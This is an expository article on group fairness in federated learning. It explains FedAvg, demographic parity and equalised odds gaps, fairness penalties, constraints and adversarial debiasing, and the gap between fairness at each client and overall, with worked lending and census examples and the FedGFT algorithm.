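# Fairness penalties, fairness constraints and adversarial debiasing in federated learning

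## Federated training, group fairness and the two methods on pooled data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a coordinating server, which merges the versions and sends the result back to the clients. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, since much of the data on a phone is too private or too large to upload.

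Like any other model, a federated model can treat demographic groups unequally. For example, a lending model might reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Two kinds of methods try to correct this during training. The first measures the gap between groups and either adds it to the training objective as a penalty or sets a limit on it. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains another model (the adversary) to guess a person's group from what the main model produces, while training the main model to make those guesses fail. Both were first developed for pooled data, where one party can see every record, and are easiest to understand in that setting.

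### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. It looks for model weights w that minimise

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w)

where nₖ is the number of records at client k, n is the total, and Fₖ is the average loss (the measure of prediction error) on that client's records. A client with ten times the data therefore counts ten times as much. One round goes as follows.

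1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen client cuts its data into small batches and works through them one or more times. For each batch b it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η is the step size.
3. The client sends its new weights to the server.
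4. The server averages the weights it has received, in proportion to each client's number of records, and the next round starts from that average.

If every client takes one gradient step using all its data, averaging the resulting models gives exactly the same result as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues started from this case and let clients take many steps between averages, because sending a model from a phone is a far greater burden than computing on it. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the result is no longer equivalent to gradient descent on the pooled data, because each client drifts towards a model that suits its own records. This drift can be large when clients' data differ in kind.

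This objective does not take groups into account. If a group supplies 5% of the records, its losses carry 5% of the weight in f, so a model can perform badly on that group while raising f only slightly.

FedAvg assumes horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold the same features about different people, as when two hospitals record the same fields for their own patients. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features about the same people. For example, a bank may have a customer's repayment records and a shop the same customer's purchase records. Neither can run the whole model alone, so they match their records and exchange intermediate results for each person. One party may then hold the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the model should not discriminate) while another holds the outcome to predict.

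### Measuring the gap between groups

Most of the measures are calculated from counts. The counts below are for an ordinary model that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). They used Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 that much of this literature relies on. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

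| | High earners | …whom the model predicts "high" | Low earners | …whom the model predicts "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 590 | 325 | 4,831 | 120 |
| Men | 3,256 | 2,062 | 7,604 | 697 |

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The model predicts "high" for 445 of 5,421 women (8.2%) and 2,759 of 10,860 men (25.4%), a gap of 17.2 percentage points.

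The **equal opportunity gap** is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the share of actual high earners that the model classifies as high earners. The rate is 55.1% for women and 63.3% for men, so the gap is 8.2 percentage points.

The **equalised odds gap** also includes the difference in false positive rates, the share of low earners whom the model wrongly predicts to be high earners. The rate is 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men, a difference of 6.7 points. Some studies report the larger of the two differences (8.2 here) and others report their sum (14.9), so figures from different papers often cannot be compared directly.

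These measures can conflict. In the census file, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men are high earners, so a perfect predictor would have an equalised odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 19 points, wider than that of the flawed model above. Which gap to close depends on how far one trusts the labels. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, argue that equal rates of positive decisions make sense where past decisions, and so the labels, are biased against a group. They think a measure based on errors may fit better where one can tell whether a past decision was right.

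Much federated work uses "fairness" to mean similar accuracy for every client. The same table shows how far this can differ from group fairness. The model is right about 92.9% of the women and 82.6% of the men, because so few women in the file are high earners that predicting "low" is nearly always correct. If one client held the women's records and another the men's, a method for evening out accuracy would try to improve the model for the men, although it misses a larger share of the high earners among the women. A client may also hold records from several groups, so treating clients alike does not ensure that groups are treated alike. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions of fairness in use, including group fairness, rewards in proportion to a client's contribution and fair waiting times for payment. *A Survey on Group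 Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found 231 works with "federated" and a fairness term in the title, of which 48 dealt specifically with groups.

### Penalties and constraints

A developer can make a model fairer by altering the data before training, changing the training itself, or adjusting the predictions afterwards. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these by their usual names, pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Penalties, constraints and adversaries are all forms of in-processing, and *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, describes a penalty and an adversary under that heading. In-processing suits federated learning because it works through the gradients, which already shape the updates that clients send. Post-processing often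 applies a separate cut-off to each group, which requires knowing a person's group when making the decision.

An early penalty comes from Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. They took logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, and minimised the prediction loss plus κR (with a routine term against overfitting), where κ is a weight that the user chooses and

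R = Σᵢ Σ_y M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) · ln [ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y) ]

Here M is the model's probability of outcome y for person i, who has features xᵢ and belongs to group sᵢ. P(y | sᵢ) is the average of that probability over the person's group, and P(y) is the average over everybody. R estimates the mutual information between prediction and group, or how much you can learn about one from the other. If both groups receive the same average prediction, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the penalty is 0. The averages run over the whole dataset, so each person's share of the penalty depends on everyone else's predictions. The averages are easy to compute on pooled data, but a federated client can compute only its own part of them.

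On the census data, plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 85.1% and a demographic parity gap of 18.9 points. A penalty weight of 15 reduced the gap to 5.0 points and the accuracy to 80.1%; a weight of 30 reduced them to 1.0 point and 76.9%. That accuracy is barely above the 76.4% that a model would get by predicting low income for everyone, which would also leave no gap. Kamishima and colleagues also measured how much information the predictions carried about sex for each unit of information about income. At the heaviest weight that ratio nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.39, because the predictions lost information about income faster than information about sex. The penalty also gives the objective many local minima at large weights, and in a test on synthetic data the results became unstable once the weight passed 200.

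Zafar and colleagues wanted an objective without that defect, and a limit in place of a price. Their classifier minimises its ordinary loss subject to

−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

where zᵢ marks the person's group as 0 or 1, z̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the "yes" side. The middle expression is the covariance between group and distance. It would be more direct to limit the difference in positive rates, but that difference changes only when somebody crosses the boundary, so it gives an optimiser little to follow. The covariance changes smoothly. For linear classifiers it also keeps the problem convex, which rules out inferior local minima.

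Covariance is only a proxy for the difference in positive rates. Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average signed distance from the boundary. The averages could match even if one group sat entirely just above the boundary and the other had half its members far above and half below, giving positive rates of 100% and 50%. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal rates on their two real datasets, but they say that they observed this relation and did not derive it.

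Fairness constraints and fairness penalties are closely related. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and move it into the objective, where the multiplier acts as a penalty weight. The user sets the tolerated gap c and the solver finds the weight, whereas with Kamishima's method the user sets the weight and observes the resulting gap. In tests the two performed about equally, with the constraint slightly better on the census data and slightly worse on a bank-marketing dataset. Kamishima's model uses the person's sex to make a prediction, while Zafar's constrained model uses group membership only in training, which matters where the law forbids basing a decision on it.

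### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula for the gap with a second model. The predictor, with weights W and loss L_P, produces an output ŷ. The adversary, with its own loss L_A, tries to work out the protected attribute from ŷ. What else it sees decides which gap the method attacks:

- For demographic parity it sees ŷ alone. If it cannot beat guessing, ŷ carries no trace of the group.
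- For equalised odds it sees ŷ and the true label y. It can then exploit only what ŷ reveals about the group beyond what y already reveals.
- For equal opportunity it sees ŷ, and trains only on people with the favourable true label.

In each case ŷ is the model's graded score and not its final yes or no, since gradients cannot pass through a hard decision. The adversary takes ordinary steps to lower L_A. The predictor steps against this combination:

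∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

All gradients are with respect to W. The first term improves the predictions. The last pushes W in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, with strength α. The middle term is needed because a step that improves the predictions may also make the group easier to guess, and this effect could outweigh the last term. Subtracting the projection removes the part of the first gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so the update never moves W in a direction that lowers the adversary's loss.

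This provably works in the ideal case. If the best possible adversary does no better than guessing, ŷ is independent of the group, because any dependence would let that adversary do better. But training may not reach that point, because the convergence argument assumes a loss surface of a shape that neural networks do not have, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A weak adversary also gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if an adversary restricted to linear functions does no better than guessing, this shows only that no linear relationship remains.

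Their census experiment gave the adversary both ŷ and y, aiming for equalised odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in true positive rates fell from 8.2 points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 points to 0.5. The remaining gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. The demographic parity gap also fell, from 17.2 points to 10.0, although this adversary was not designed to reduce it.

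The gap in true positive rates narrowed almost entirely because the debiased model missed more high-earning men. It found 327 of the 590 high-earning women, up from 325 before debiasing, while the number of high-earning men it found fell from 2,062 to 1,840. The number of low-earning women it mistook for high earners rose from 120 to 313. Whether these changes are an improvement depends on what the prediction is for, not just on the size of the gap. Penalties and constraints can also narrow a gap by lowering the better-treated group's rate. On the bank data, Zafar's classifiers reached equal rates solely by withdrawing positive predictions from that group.

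At first, the method got stuck in local minima and often ended nearer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by increasing α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps while reducing the step size. They describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and say it diverges quickly when the settings are wrong.

### Hiding the attribute inside the model

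In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) applied the adversary at an earlier stage of the model. Their system, LAFTR, has an encoder that turns each input into a list of numbers, the internal representation Z. The classifier predicts the outcome from Z, and the adversary also takes Z as input. Madras and colleagues had in mind a data owner who passes Z to other firms and cannot control what those firms train on it.

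Gradient reversal is a common way to train the encoder against the adversary. A layer between the two passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number on the way back. The adversary's own weights are still updated to improve its prediction, while the encoder's are updated to make that prediction worse. The −α∇L_A term in Zhang's update reverses the gradient in the same way, but gradient reversal omits the projection. Madras and colleagues get a similar effect by alternating between a step for the encoder and classifier with the adversary frozen and a step for the adversary with the other two frozen.

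For demographic parity, their adversary's score is the share of group 0 that it identifies correctly plus the share of group 1 that it identifies correctly, minus one. Guessing scores zero. Suppose a classifier built on Z gives a positive prediction for 25% of men and 8% of women. An adversary could copy it, labeling every positive a man and every negative a woman. It would be right about 25% of the men and 92% of the women, and would score 0.25 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.17, which is the classifier's demographic parity gap. The best adversary therefore scores at least as high as the gap of any classifier built on Z, so if its score is low, no classifier later trained on Z can have a large gap. Scoring each group separately matters when one group is much smaller, because the more usual cross-entropy loss can then mislead the adversary.

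By the same reasoning, if the adversary receives only the prediction, the label and the group, the ideal adversary's score is the gap, and training against it amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty. An adversary offers more than this penalty only when it receives the representation.

A test on insurance records of over 60,000 patients supports this. Madras and colleagues trained encoders on one task, with age (above or below 70) as the protected attribute, and then trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen representations for ten new tasks. LAFTR had the smallest equalised odds gap on seven of the ten. Representations from a network with a fairness penalty, or with an adversary that saw only outputs, did about as well on average as those learned with no fairness method. However, LAFTR did not hide age completely. Always guessing the larger age group gave about 74% accuracy, and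 a new network trained to predict the age group from an ordinary network's representations reached 78.7%. With LAFTR's representations it reached 76.1%, so nearly half of the advantage over guessing remained.

### Recent comparisons on pooled data

In theory, then, an adversary that sees only outputs should do no worse than a penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, tested both on the census data with sex as the protected attribute. Figures below are percentages or percentage points, and ± shows the spread between runs.

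| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Penalty on the demographic parity gap | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 81.81 ± 0.52 | 0.71 ± 0.40 | 12.45 ± 2.38 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.31 ± 0.47 | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 2.27 ± 1.04 |
| Adversary | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

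Each penalty reliably reduced the disparity it targets, but two of them also widened the gap they don't target. The plain demographic parity penalty more than doubled the difference in true positive rates, which is a risk when the groups' actual base rates differ. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, proposed by Liu and colleagues, compares the full distribution of predictions in each group instead of the averages, and it narrowed both gaps. However, doubling its weight from 0.05 to 0.1 made fairness markedly worse.

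The adversary lowered accuracy by four points and left the demographic parity gap unchanged. Its results also varied far more from run to run, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of optimising against an opponent. Zhang and colleagues had reported similar instability seven years earlier. However, with a carefully chosen schedule, they had cut the difference in true positive rates to about one point on the same census data, whereas Liu and colleagues' adversary closed no gap. Tuning probably explains much of this contrast, and researchers proposing a penalty have less reason to tune the adversary carefully.

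This comparison also rests on a single dataset, and the choice of dataset matters. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* cites a 2023 benchmark which found that some popular fairness datasets do not consistently show unfairness to begin with. In Liu's results on a newer set of census income records, for example, a network with no fairness method had an equal opportunity gap between the sexes of 2.13 points, smaller than the spread between runs of 3.64.

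## Why fairness at each client is not fairness overall

A model trained on pooled data has one demographic parity gap, but a federated model has one at each client, measured on that client's records, and another measured on all clients' records together. The model is locally fair if the gap at every client is small, and globally fair if the overall gap is small. The simplest way to use a penalty, constraint or adversary in federated learning is local debiasing, in which every client applies the method to its own records and the server averages the resulting models as usual. Clients don't have to send statistics about their groups. But local debiasing can make the gap small at every client and still leave a large gap overall.

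### Two lenders

Suppose two banks share a model that decides on loans.

| | Men | Approved | Women | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Bank 2 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) |

Each bank approves men and women at the same rate, so both local gaps are zero. Yet 56% of men and 24% of women get a loan, a global gap of 32 points. This form of Simpson's paradox arises because most of the men apply to the bank with the higher approval rate.

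In general, if every local gap is zero, each client c has a single approval rate r_c, and

global gap = | Σ_c r_c × (share of all men who are at c − share of all women who are at c) |

Suppose two banks are the clients, and each approves men and women at the same rate. The overall gap between men's and women's approval rates is then the difference between the two banks' approval rates times the difference between the shares of men and women who go to the first bank: (60% − 20%) × (90% − 10%) = 32 points. The gap is zero only if the banks have the same approval rate or men and women are split between them in the same proportions. With three or more banks, the gap can also be zero if the differences happen to cancel out.

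Local gaps can cancel too. Suppose each bank has 500 men and 500 women. Bank 1 approves 60% of its men and 20% of its women, while bank 2 approves 20% of its men and 60% of its women. Overall, 40% of men and 40% of women get a loan. The global gap is zero, so an auditor who saw only the totals would miss the 40-point gap at each bank.

The first case is hard to repair. Suppose the banks still approve 600 and 200 applicants but change who gets the loans. Even if bank 1 approved every woman who applied and bank 2 approved only women, 50% of men and 30% of women would get a loan overall. Closing the gap requires moving approvals from bank 1 to bank 2. For example, if each bank approved 40% of its applicants, bank 1 would turn down 200 people it now accepts, and bank 2 would lend to 200 people it now rejects.

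### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give these cases names. They measure disparity as mutual information, the quantity that Kamishima's penalty estimates. Global disparity, I(A; Ŷ), is how much the prediction Ŷ reveals about a person's group A. Local disparity, I(A; Ŷ | C), is how much it reveals to someone who already knows the person's client C. The second equals the average of the clients' own disparities, weighted by their numbers of records, so a large disparity at a very small client hardly affects it. Each is zero exactly when the corresponding demographic parity gaps are zero. Hamman and Dutta split them as follows, with no part ever negative:

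global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Unique disparity counts towards both global and local disparity. Formally, it is the lowest local disparity possible given the overall relation between group and prediction and how the groups are spread over the clients. If both banks had equal numbers of men and women and the model approved all the men and none of the women, all of the disparity would be unique, and it would be one bit both globally and locally.

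Redundant disparity is information about the group that the prediction and the client both carry. In the first lending example, approved applicants are more likely to be men, but only because they are more likely to have gone to bank 1. The global disparity is 0.079 bits, all redundant. Masked disparity is information about the group that appears only when the prediction and the client are considered together. In the second example, one can't infer anything about an applicant's sex from an approval without knowing which bank gave it. The local disparity is 0.125 bits, all masked.

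Hamman and Dutta also prove a limit on the corresponding gap in approval rates, which is easier to picture than a disparity in bits. The gap is at most √(I/2) / (2α(1 − α)), where α is one group's share of the population and I is the disparity in natural-logarithm units (bits times 0.693). In the first example, the limit is 33 percentage points and the actual gap is 32.

The decomposition shows when one kind of fairness implies the other. In a locally fair model, only redundant disparity can remain, so the model is also globally fair if and only if its redundant disparity is zero. Redundant disparity cannot exceed I(A; C), the amount of information about the group that one gets from knowing only the client. If all clients have the same mix of groups, I(A; C) is zero and local fairness guarantees global fairness. If the mixes differ only slightly, little redundant disparity is possible. In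 the lending example, the limit is high, at 0.53 bits, because knowing the bank lets one guess the applicant's sex correctly nine times in ten. Conversely, a globally fair model is locally fair if and only if its masked disparity is zero.

A model can always be fair both at each client and overall, for example by approving everybody, but it may be less accurate as a result. Hamman and Dutta calculate the highest accuracy such a model can reach by solving a convex optimisation problem over every possible relation between predictions, true labels, groups and clients, so the result does not depend on the training method. On synthetic data where one client had 90% women and the other 90% men, they found that no model free of both disparities could be more than 64% accurate.

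They also trained models on the Adult census records with a demographic parity penalty at each client. The penalty reduced global disparity when both clients had the same mix of men and women, but increased it in both of the uneven splits they tried.

### Local, federated and pooled training compared

Clients could debias locally without federated averaging. Each would train a fair model to completion and send it once, and the server would combine the models' predictions. This exposes less information than many rounds of averaging. Clients could instead give up privacy and pool their data. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) compares the smallest global demographic parity gap that each approach can reach.

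Their proofs assume a simple world. All clients have the same amount of data, and there are two groups, two outcomes and one continuous feature x. The chance of a positive outcome rises with x in the same way for everyone, whatever their group or client. A classifier may use a different cut-off for each group and may randomise. Each client knows its exact data distribution, so sampling error plays no part. The three approaches then become three optimisation problems:

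1. **Ensemble.** Each client i minimises its own error, subject to a limit εᵢ on its own gap. The server averages the clients' classifiers, which amounts to picking one at random for each decision.
2. **Locally fair federated averaging.** The clients jointly minimise the overall error, subject to a limit εᵢ on the gap at each client i.
3. **Pooled training.** One party minimises the overall error, subject to a limit ε on the overall gap.

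Zeng and colleagues prove that the ensemble can still have some gap whatever limits the clients choose, even if every client has the same mix of groups. With two clients, the proof requires the most accurate unconstrained classifier to favour a different group at each client. It also requires that, when the limits are tight, the ensemble still favours the group that this classifier favours overall.

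They give a limiting case in which fair models combine into an unfair one. At client 1, x averages 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 70. At client 2, the standard deviation is 1, and x averages 3 in group A and −1 in group B. A positive outcome is more likely than not when x is above 0, so client 1 uses a cut-off of 0 for everyone, which is fair on its own data. Client 2 can equalise its positive rates with a cut-off of 2 for group A and −2 for group B, which accepts 84% of each. But the ensemble uses client 1's classifier for half of the decisions at client 2, and there that classifier accepts 99.9% of group A and 16% of group B. This 84-point gap affects a quarter of all decisions. The other three quarters are fair or nearly so, which leaves a global gap of about 21 points.

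Locally fair federated averaging can bring the global gap to zero when all clients have the same mix of groups. The global gap is then the average of the local gaps, with gaps in opposite directions given opposite signs, so setting every local limit to zero is enough. Hamman and Dutta find that local fairness guarantees global fairness under the same condition.

When the mix of groups differs between clients, locally fair federated averaging cannot match pooled training on some data distributions, though Zeng and colleagues note that this is not true of all distributions. The proof uses an extreme case in which one client has only group A and the other has only group B. Neither client has a local gap to limit, so the constraints have no effect. Training then returns the most accurate classifier, whatever its global gap, while pooled training can still reach a global gap of zero.

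These theorems compare only the smallest reachable gaps, not the accuracy at a given gap. They also assume that federated averaging solves the second problem exactly, based on a convergence theorem for strongly convex losses. Neural networks do not have such losses, and the predicted order held only partly when Zeng and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks. They measured the gap as the largest difference between a group's positive rate and the overall positive rate. The ensemble had a smaller average gap than locally fair federated averaging on three of four datasets. On Adult, for example, the gaps were 3.4 and 12.3 points, although results varied a lot between runs. Pooled training had a smaller gap than either on all four datasets. The evidence that local debiasing falls short of pooled training is therefore stronger than the evidence that federated averaging improves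 on an ensemble. Zeng and colleagues designed their own algorithm, FedFB, to approach pooled training by having clients also send statistics about their groups.

### Unequal base rates

Suppose that the lending model in the first example is always right: 60% of the applicants at bank 1 would repay and 20% at bank 2, with no difference between men and women at either. The perfect model is then locally fair but has a global gap of 32 points, and any model without that gap must make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a minimum. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

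error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ | p₀ − p₁ |

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive.

If a share p of a group is truly positive and the model labels a share q positive, the model must misclassify at least |p − q| of the group. Demographic parity requires q to be the same for both groups. If the truly positive shares of the two groups are p₀ and p₁, their error rates are at least |p₀ − q| and |p₁ − q|, which add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

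In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points. If the model predicts "high" for 20% of each group, it misclassifies at least 11.0% of the men and 8.7% of the women. Whatever rate it uses for both groups, at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that this minimum could be large in criminal justice, where base rates may differ widely. If the model has a demographic parity gap of d, the minimum sum of the error rates falls by d.

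On Adult, the bound rules out a perfect model with demographic parity, but not one as accurate as today's ordinary models. An ordinary neural network that Zhao and Gordon trained on the pooled data had error rates for men and women that added up to 27.5 points, already well above the minimum. Adding an adversary cut its demographic parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 29.5. The bound also ignores the groups' sizes. Men make up about two thirds of this file, so a model could reach parity by predicting "high" for 31% of each group and misclassifying 19.7% of the women, who are only 6.4% of everyone in the file.

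The same reasoning applies at each client, using that client's own base rates. If a perfect model makes the decisions in both lending examples, local parity requires no errors in the first, but global parity requires error rates that add up to at least 32 percentage points. In the second, global parity requires no errors, but local parity requires error rates that add up to at least 40 points at each bank.

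The bound does not apply to equalised odds, because a perfect model always satisfies that criterion, whatever the base rates. It lets the share of positive predictions differ between groups, so the step in the proof that uses the same q for both does not hold.

Local and global fairness can still differ under equalised odds when the model is imperfect. Suppose a model detects 60% of cases at one hospital and 20% at another, for men and women alike. If 90% of ill men go to the first hospital and 90% of ill women go to the second, the overall true positive rates are again 56% for men and 24% for women.

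### What each requirement costs in accuracy

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, estimate the cost for imperfect models with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear. The unknowns are the rates z(y, a, c): the share of people with true outcome y, in group a at client c, whom the final model classifies correctly. For equalised odds, the program maximises

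accuracy = Σ P(y, a, c) · z(y, a, c)

subject to these limits for every outcome y:

- at each client c, z(y, 0, c) and z(y, 1, c) differ by at most ε_c (local fairness);
- the averages of z(y, 0, c) and z(y, 1, c) over clients, weighted by where each group's people with outcome y are, differ by at most ε₀ (global fairness).

The rates must also be achievable. Finding the exact set of achievable rates takes a lot of computation when there are many possible outcomes, so Duan and colleagues use a smaller set. It contains the rates one can reach by using an ordinary federated model's predictions for some people, chosen at random, and giving the others a fixed answer. The clients send the server counts of predictions and outcomes by group, the server solves the program, and each client randomises its decisions according to the solution.

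Suppose a single clinic has equal numbers of men and women, half of each ill. Its model detects 80% of the ill men but only 60% of the ill women, and correctly clears 90% of the healthy people in both groups. If the limit on the gap is zero, the program's best solution lowers the detection rate for men to 60%. The clinic follows the model for about 71% of men and ignores it for the rest, declaring 26% healthy and 3% ill. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and diagnoses for women do not improve.

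Because this form of post-processing considers only some of the achievable rates, the true minimum cost may be lower than the program's answer.

Duan and colleagues ran the program on three datasets with a limit of one percentage point on the local gaps, the global gap or both. They divided Adult into people with and without a doctorate and used demographic parity between the sexes. They divided public health insurance records by US state and compared true positive rates for white and non-white people. They divided 10,000 skin images among five clients by patient age and took the largest difference between the sexes in the rate of correct diagnosis, across four diagnoses. The local gap below is the average over clients, and all gaps are in percentage points.

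| Data | Requirement | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 28.7 | 22.6 | 84.5 |
| | Local | 4.4 | 2.3 | 81.0 |
| | Global | 15.5 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| | Both | 3.9 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| Health insurance | None | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8 |
| | Local | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5 |
| | Global | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6 |
| | Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4 |
| Skin images | None | 42.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
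| | Local | 11.6 | 16.1 | 69.5 |
| | Global | 24.1 | 4.8 | 74.9 |
| | Both | 11.3 | 5.6 | 69.4 |

On the Adult dataset, each requirement lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. This split is a weak test because one client holds only the people with doctorates, about 1% of the dataset, so the other client's local gap is nearly the global gap. On the insurance data, the accuracy losses were again similar, between 1.2 and 1.4 points, but imposing only the global requirement widened the average local gap from 10.3 to 16.3 points. On the skin images, global fairness lowered accuracy by half a point and local fairness by almost six. The local gap also stayed far above the one-point limit, perhaps because some clients had few images of a given diagnosis for one sex.

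In all three datasets, adding the global requirement to the local one reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The reduction depends on how the groups are distributed across clients. Duan and colleagues rearranged the skin images so that the share of women was either 40% at every client or varied from 10% to 90%. With local gaps limited to 5 points, tightening the global limit from 30 points to 5 did not reduce accuracy in the even arrangement, but reduced it by 1.8 points in the most uneven one. The theory predicts this pattern, since there can be little redundant disparity when clients have the same mix of groups.

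### Who needs which kind of fairness

Local fairness usually matters most to someone applying for a loan. In the second lending example, a woman at bank 1 is a third as likely as a man to be approved, and bank 2's preference for women does not help her. Each bank is also responsible for its own decisions and can check its local gap without anyone else's data. Hamman and Dutta cite earlier researchers who argue for local fairness because the model is used at the clients.

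Regulators and health authorities have more reason to care about global fairness because they are responsible for a whole population. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital that treats mainly White patients and another that treats mainly Black patients. A model could treat both groups alike within each hospital and still serve Black patients worse overall, for instance by missing more cases at the second hospital. Local fairness can also be meaningless when the clients are phones, because a phone usually holds only one person's data and there are no groups to compare.

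Global fairness also has drawbacks. It depends on which clients take part. If bank 2 left the federation in the first example, the 32-point gap would disappear even though no decisions had changed. Global fairness can also require a client to change its decisions because of other clients' customers, as when bank 1 has to reject 200 people it would otherwise approve. Whether that is reasonable depends on why men and women go to different banks and why the banks' approval rates differ. As with pooled data, the choice between demographic parity and equalised odds depends on how much one trusts the labels.

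Some organisations need fairness both overall and at each client. Duan and colleagues describe a hospital network that must be fair to everyone it serves and also within each hospital. They call network-wide fairness a legal requirement, but they cite a 2022 bill that the US Congress did not pass. A stronger, practical argument for needing both is that each patient deals with a single hospital, while the network chooses the model that all its hospitals use.

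## Fairness penalties and constraints: algorithms and proofs

Local debiasing can leave a large global gap, so most federated penalties and constraints target the global gap. No client can compute this gap alone. The algorithms differ mainly in what clients send to the server to work around this, and in how much their proofs simplify real training.

### Why a global penalty does not split

Federated averaging relies on the training loss being a sum over clients. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each client can compute its own term. The square of the global gap is not such a sum.

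Suppose a model gives each person a score between 0 and 1. Let Pₖ be the sum of the men's scores at client k and Qₖ the sum of the women's, and let M and W be the total numbers of men and women across all clients. Then the global gap in average scores is

G = Σₖ uₖ, where uₖ = Pₖ / M − Qₖ / W

and the gradient of the penalty λG² is

∇(λG²) = 2λG · Σₖ ∇uₖ

Once a client knows M and W, it can calculate ∇uₖ from its own records, but G depends on the scores at every client. Squaring the sum shows the same problem, because it produces cross terms such as 2u₁u₂ that depend on more than one client.

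In the first lending example, the banks' contributions of 0.48 and −0.16 add up to the global gap of 0.32, so the global penalty multiplies each bank's ∇uₖ by 0.64λ. If each bank instead penalised the square of its own gap Gₖ, the gradient would be 2λGₖ∇Gₖ. Both local gaps are zero, so this gradient is zero at both banks for any λ.

The two penalties also differ when a bank changes all its scores equally. If bank 1 lowers every score by the same amount, its local gap stays the same, but the global gap shrinks because bank 1 has 900 of the 1,000 men and only 100 of the women. The global penalty therefore pushes the model towards fewer approvals at bank 1 and more at bank 2. A shared model can make that change only if the applicants' features differ between the banks.

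*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much local penalties can miss. If no local gap exceeds α, the global gap is at most α + β, where β is the largest absolute value, across clients, of the client's ratio of men to women divided by the overall ratio, minus 1. Bank 1 has nine men for every woman and the overall ratio is one to one, so β is 8 and the limit is useless, since no gap can exceed 1. If the banks' shares of men were 55% and 45%, β would be 0.22, but the limit would still be loose. With local gaps of zero, it would be 22 percentage points, while the largest possible global gap would be 10.

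### Sending the gap through the server

The remedy is to let the server calculate G and send it back. Wang and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm, FedGFT. A version of it works as follows.

1. Before training, each client reports how many men and women it has. The server adds up the numbers and returns M and W.
2. At the start of a round, the server sends out the current model. Each client scores its own records and returns uₖ.
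3. The server adds the contributions to get G and sends back the multiplier c = 2λG.
4. Each client trains on its ordinary loss plus c(n/nₖ)uₖ, treating c as a constant. The factor n/nₖ cancels the weight nₖ/n that the server gives the client's model in the average.
5. The server averages the clients' models.

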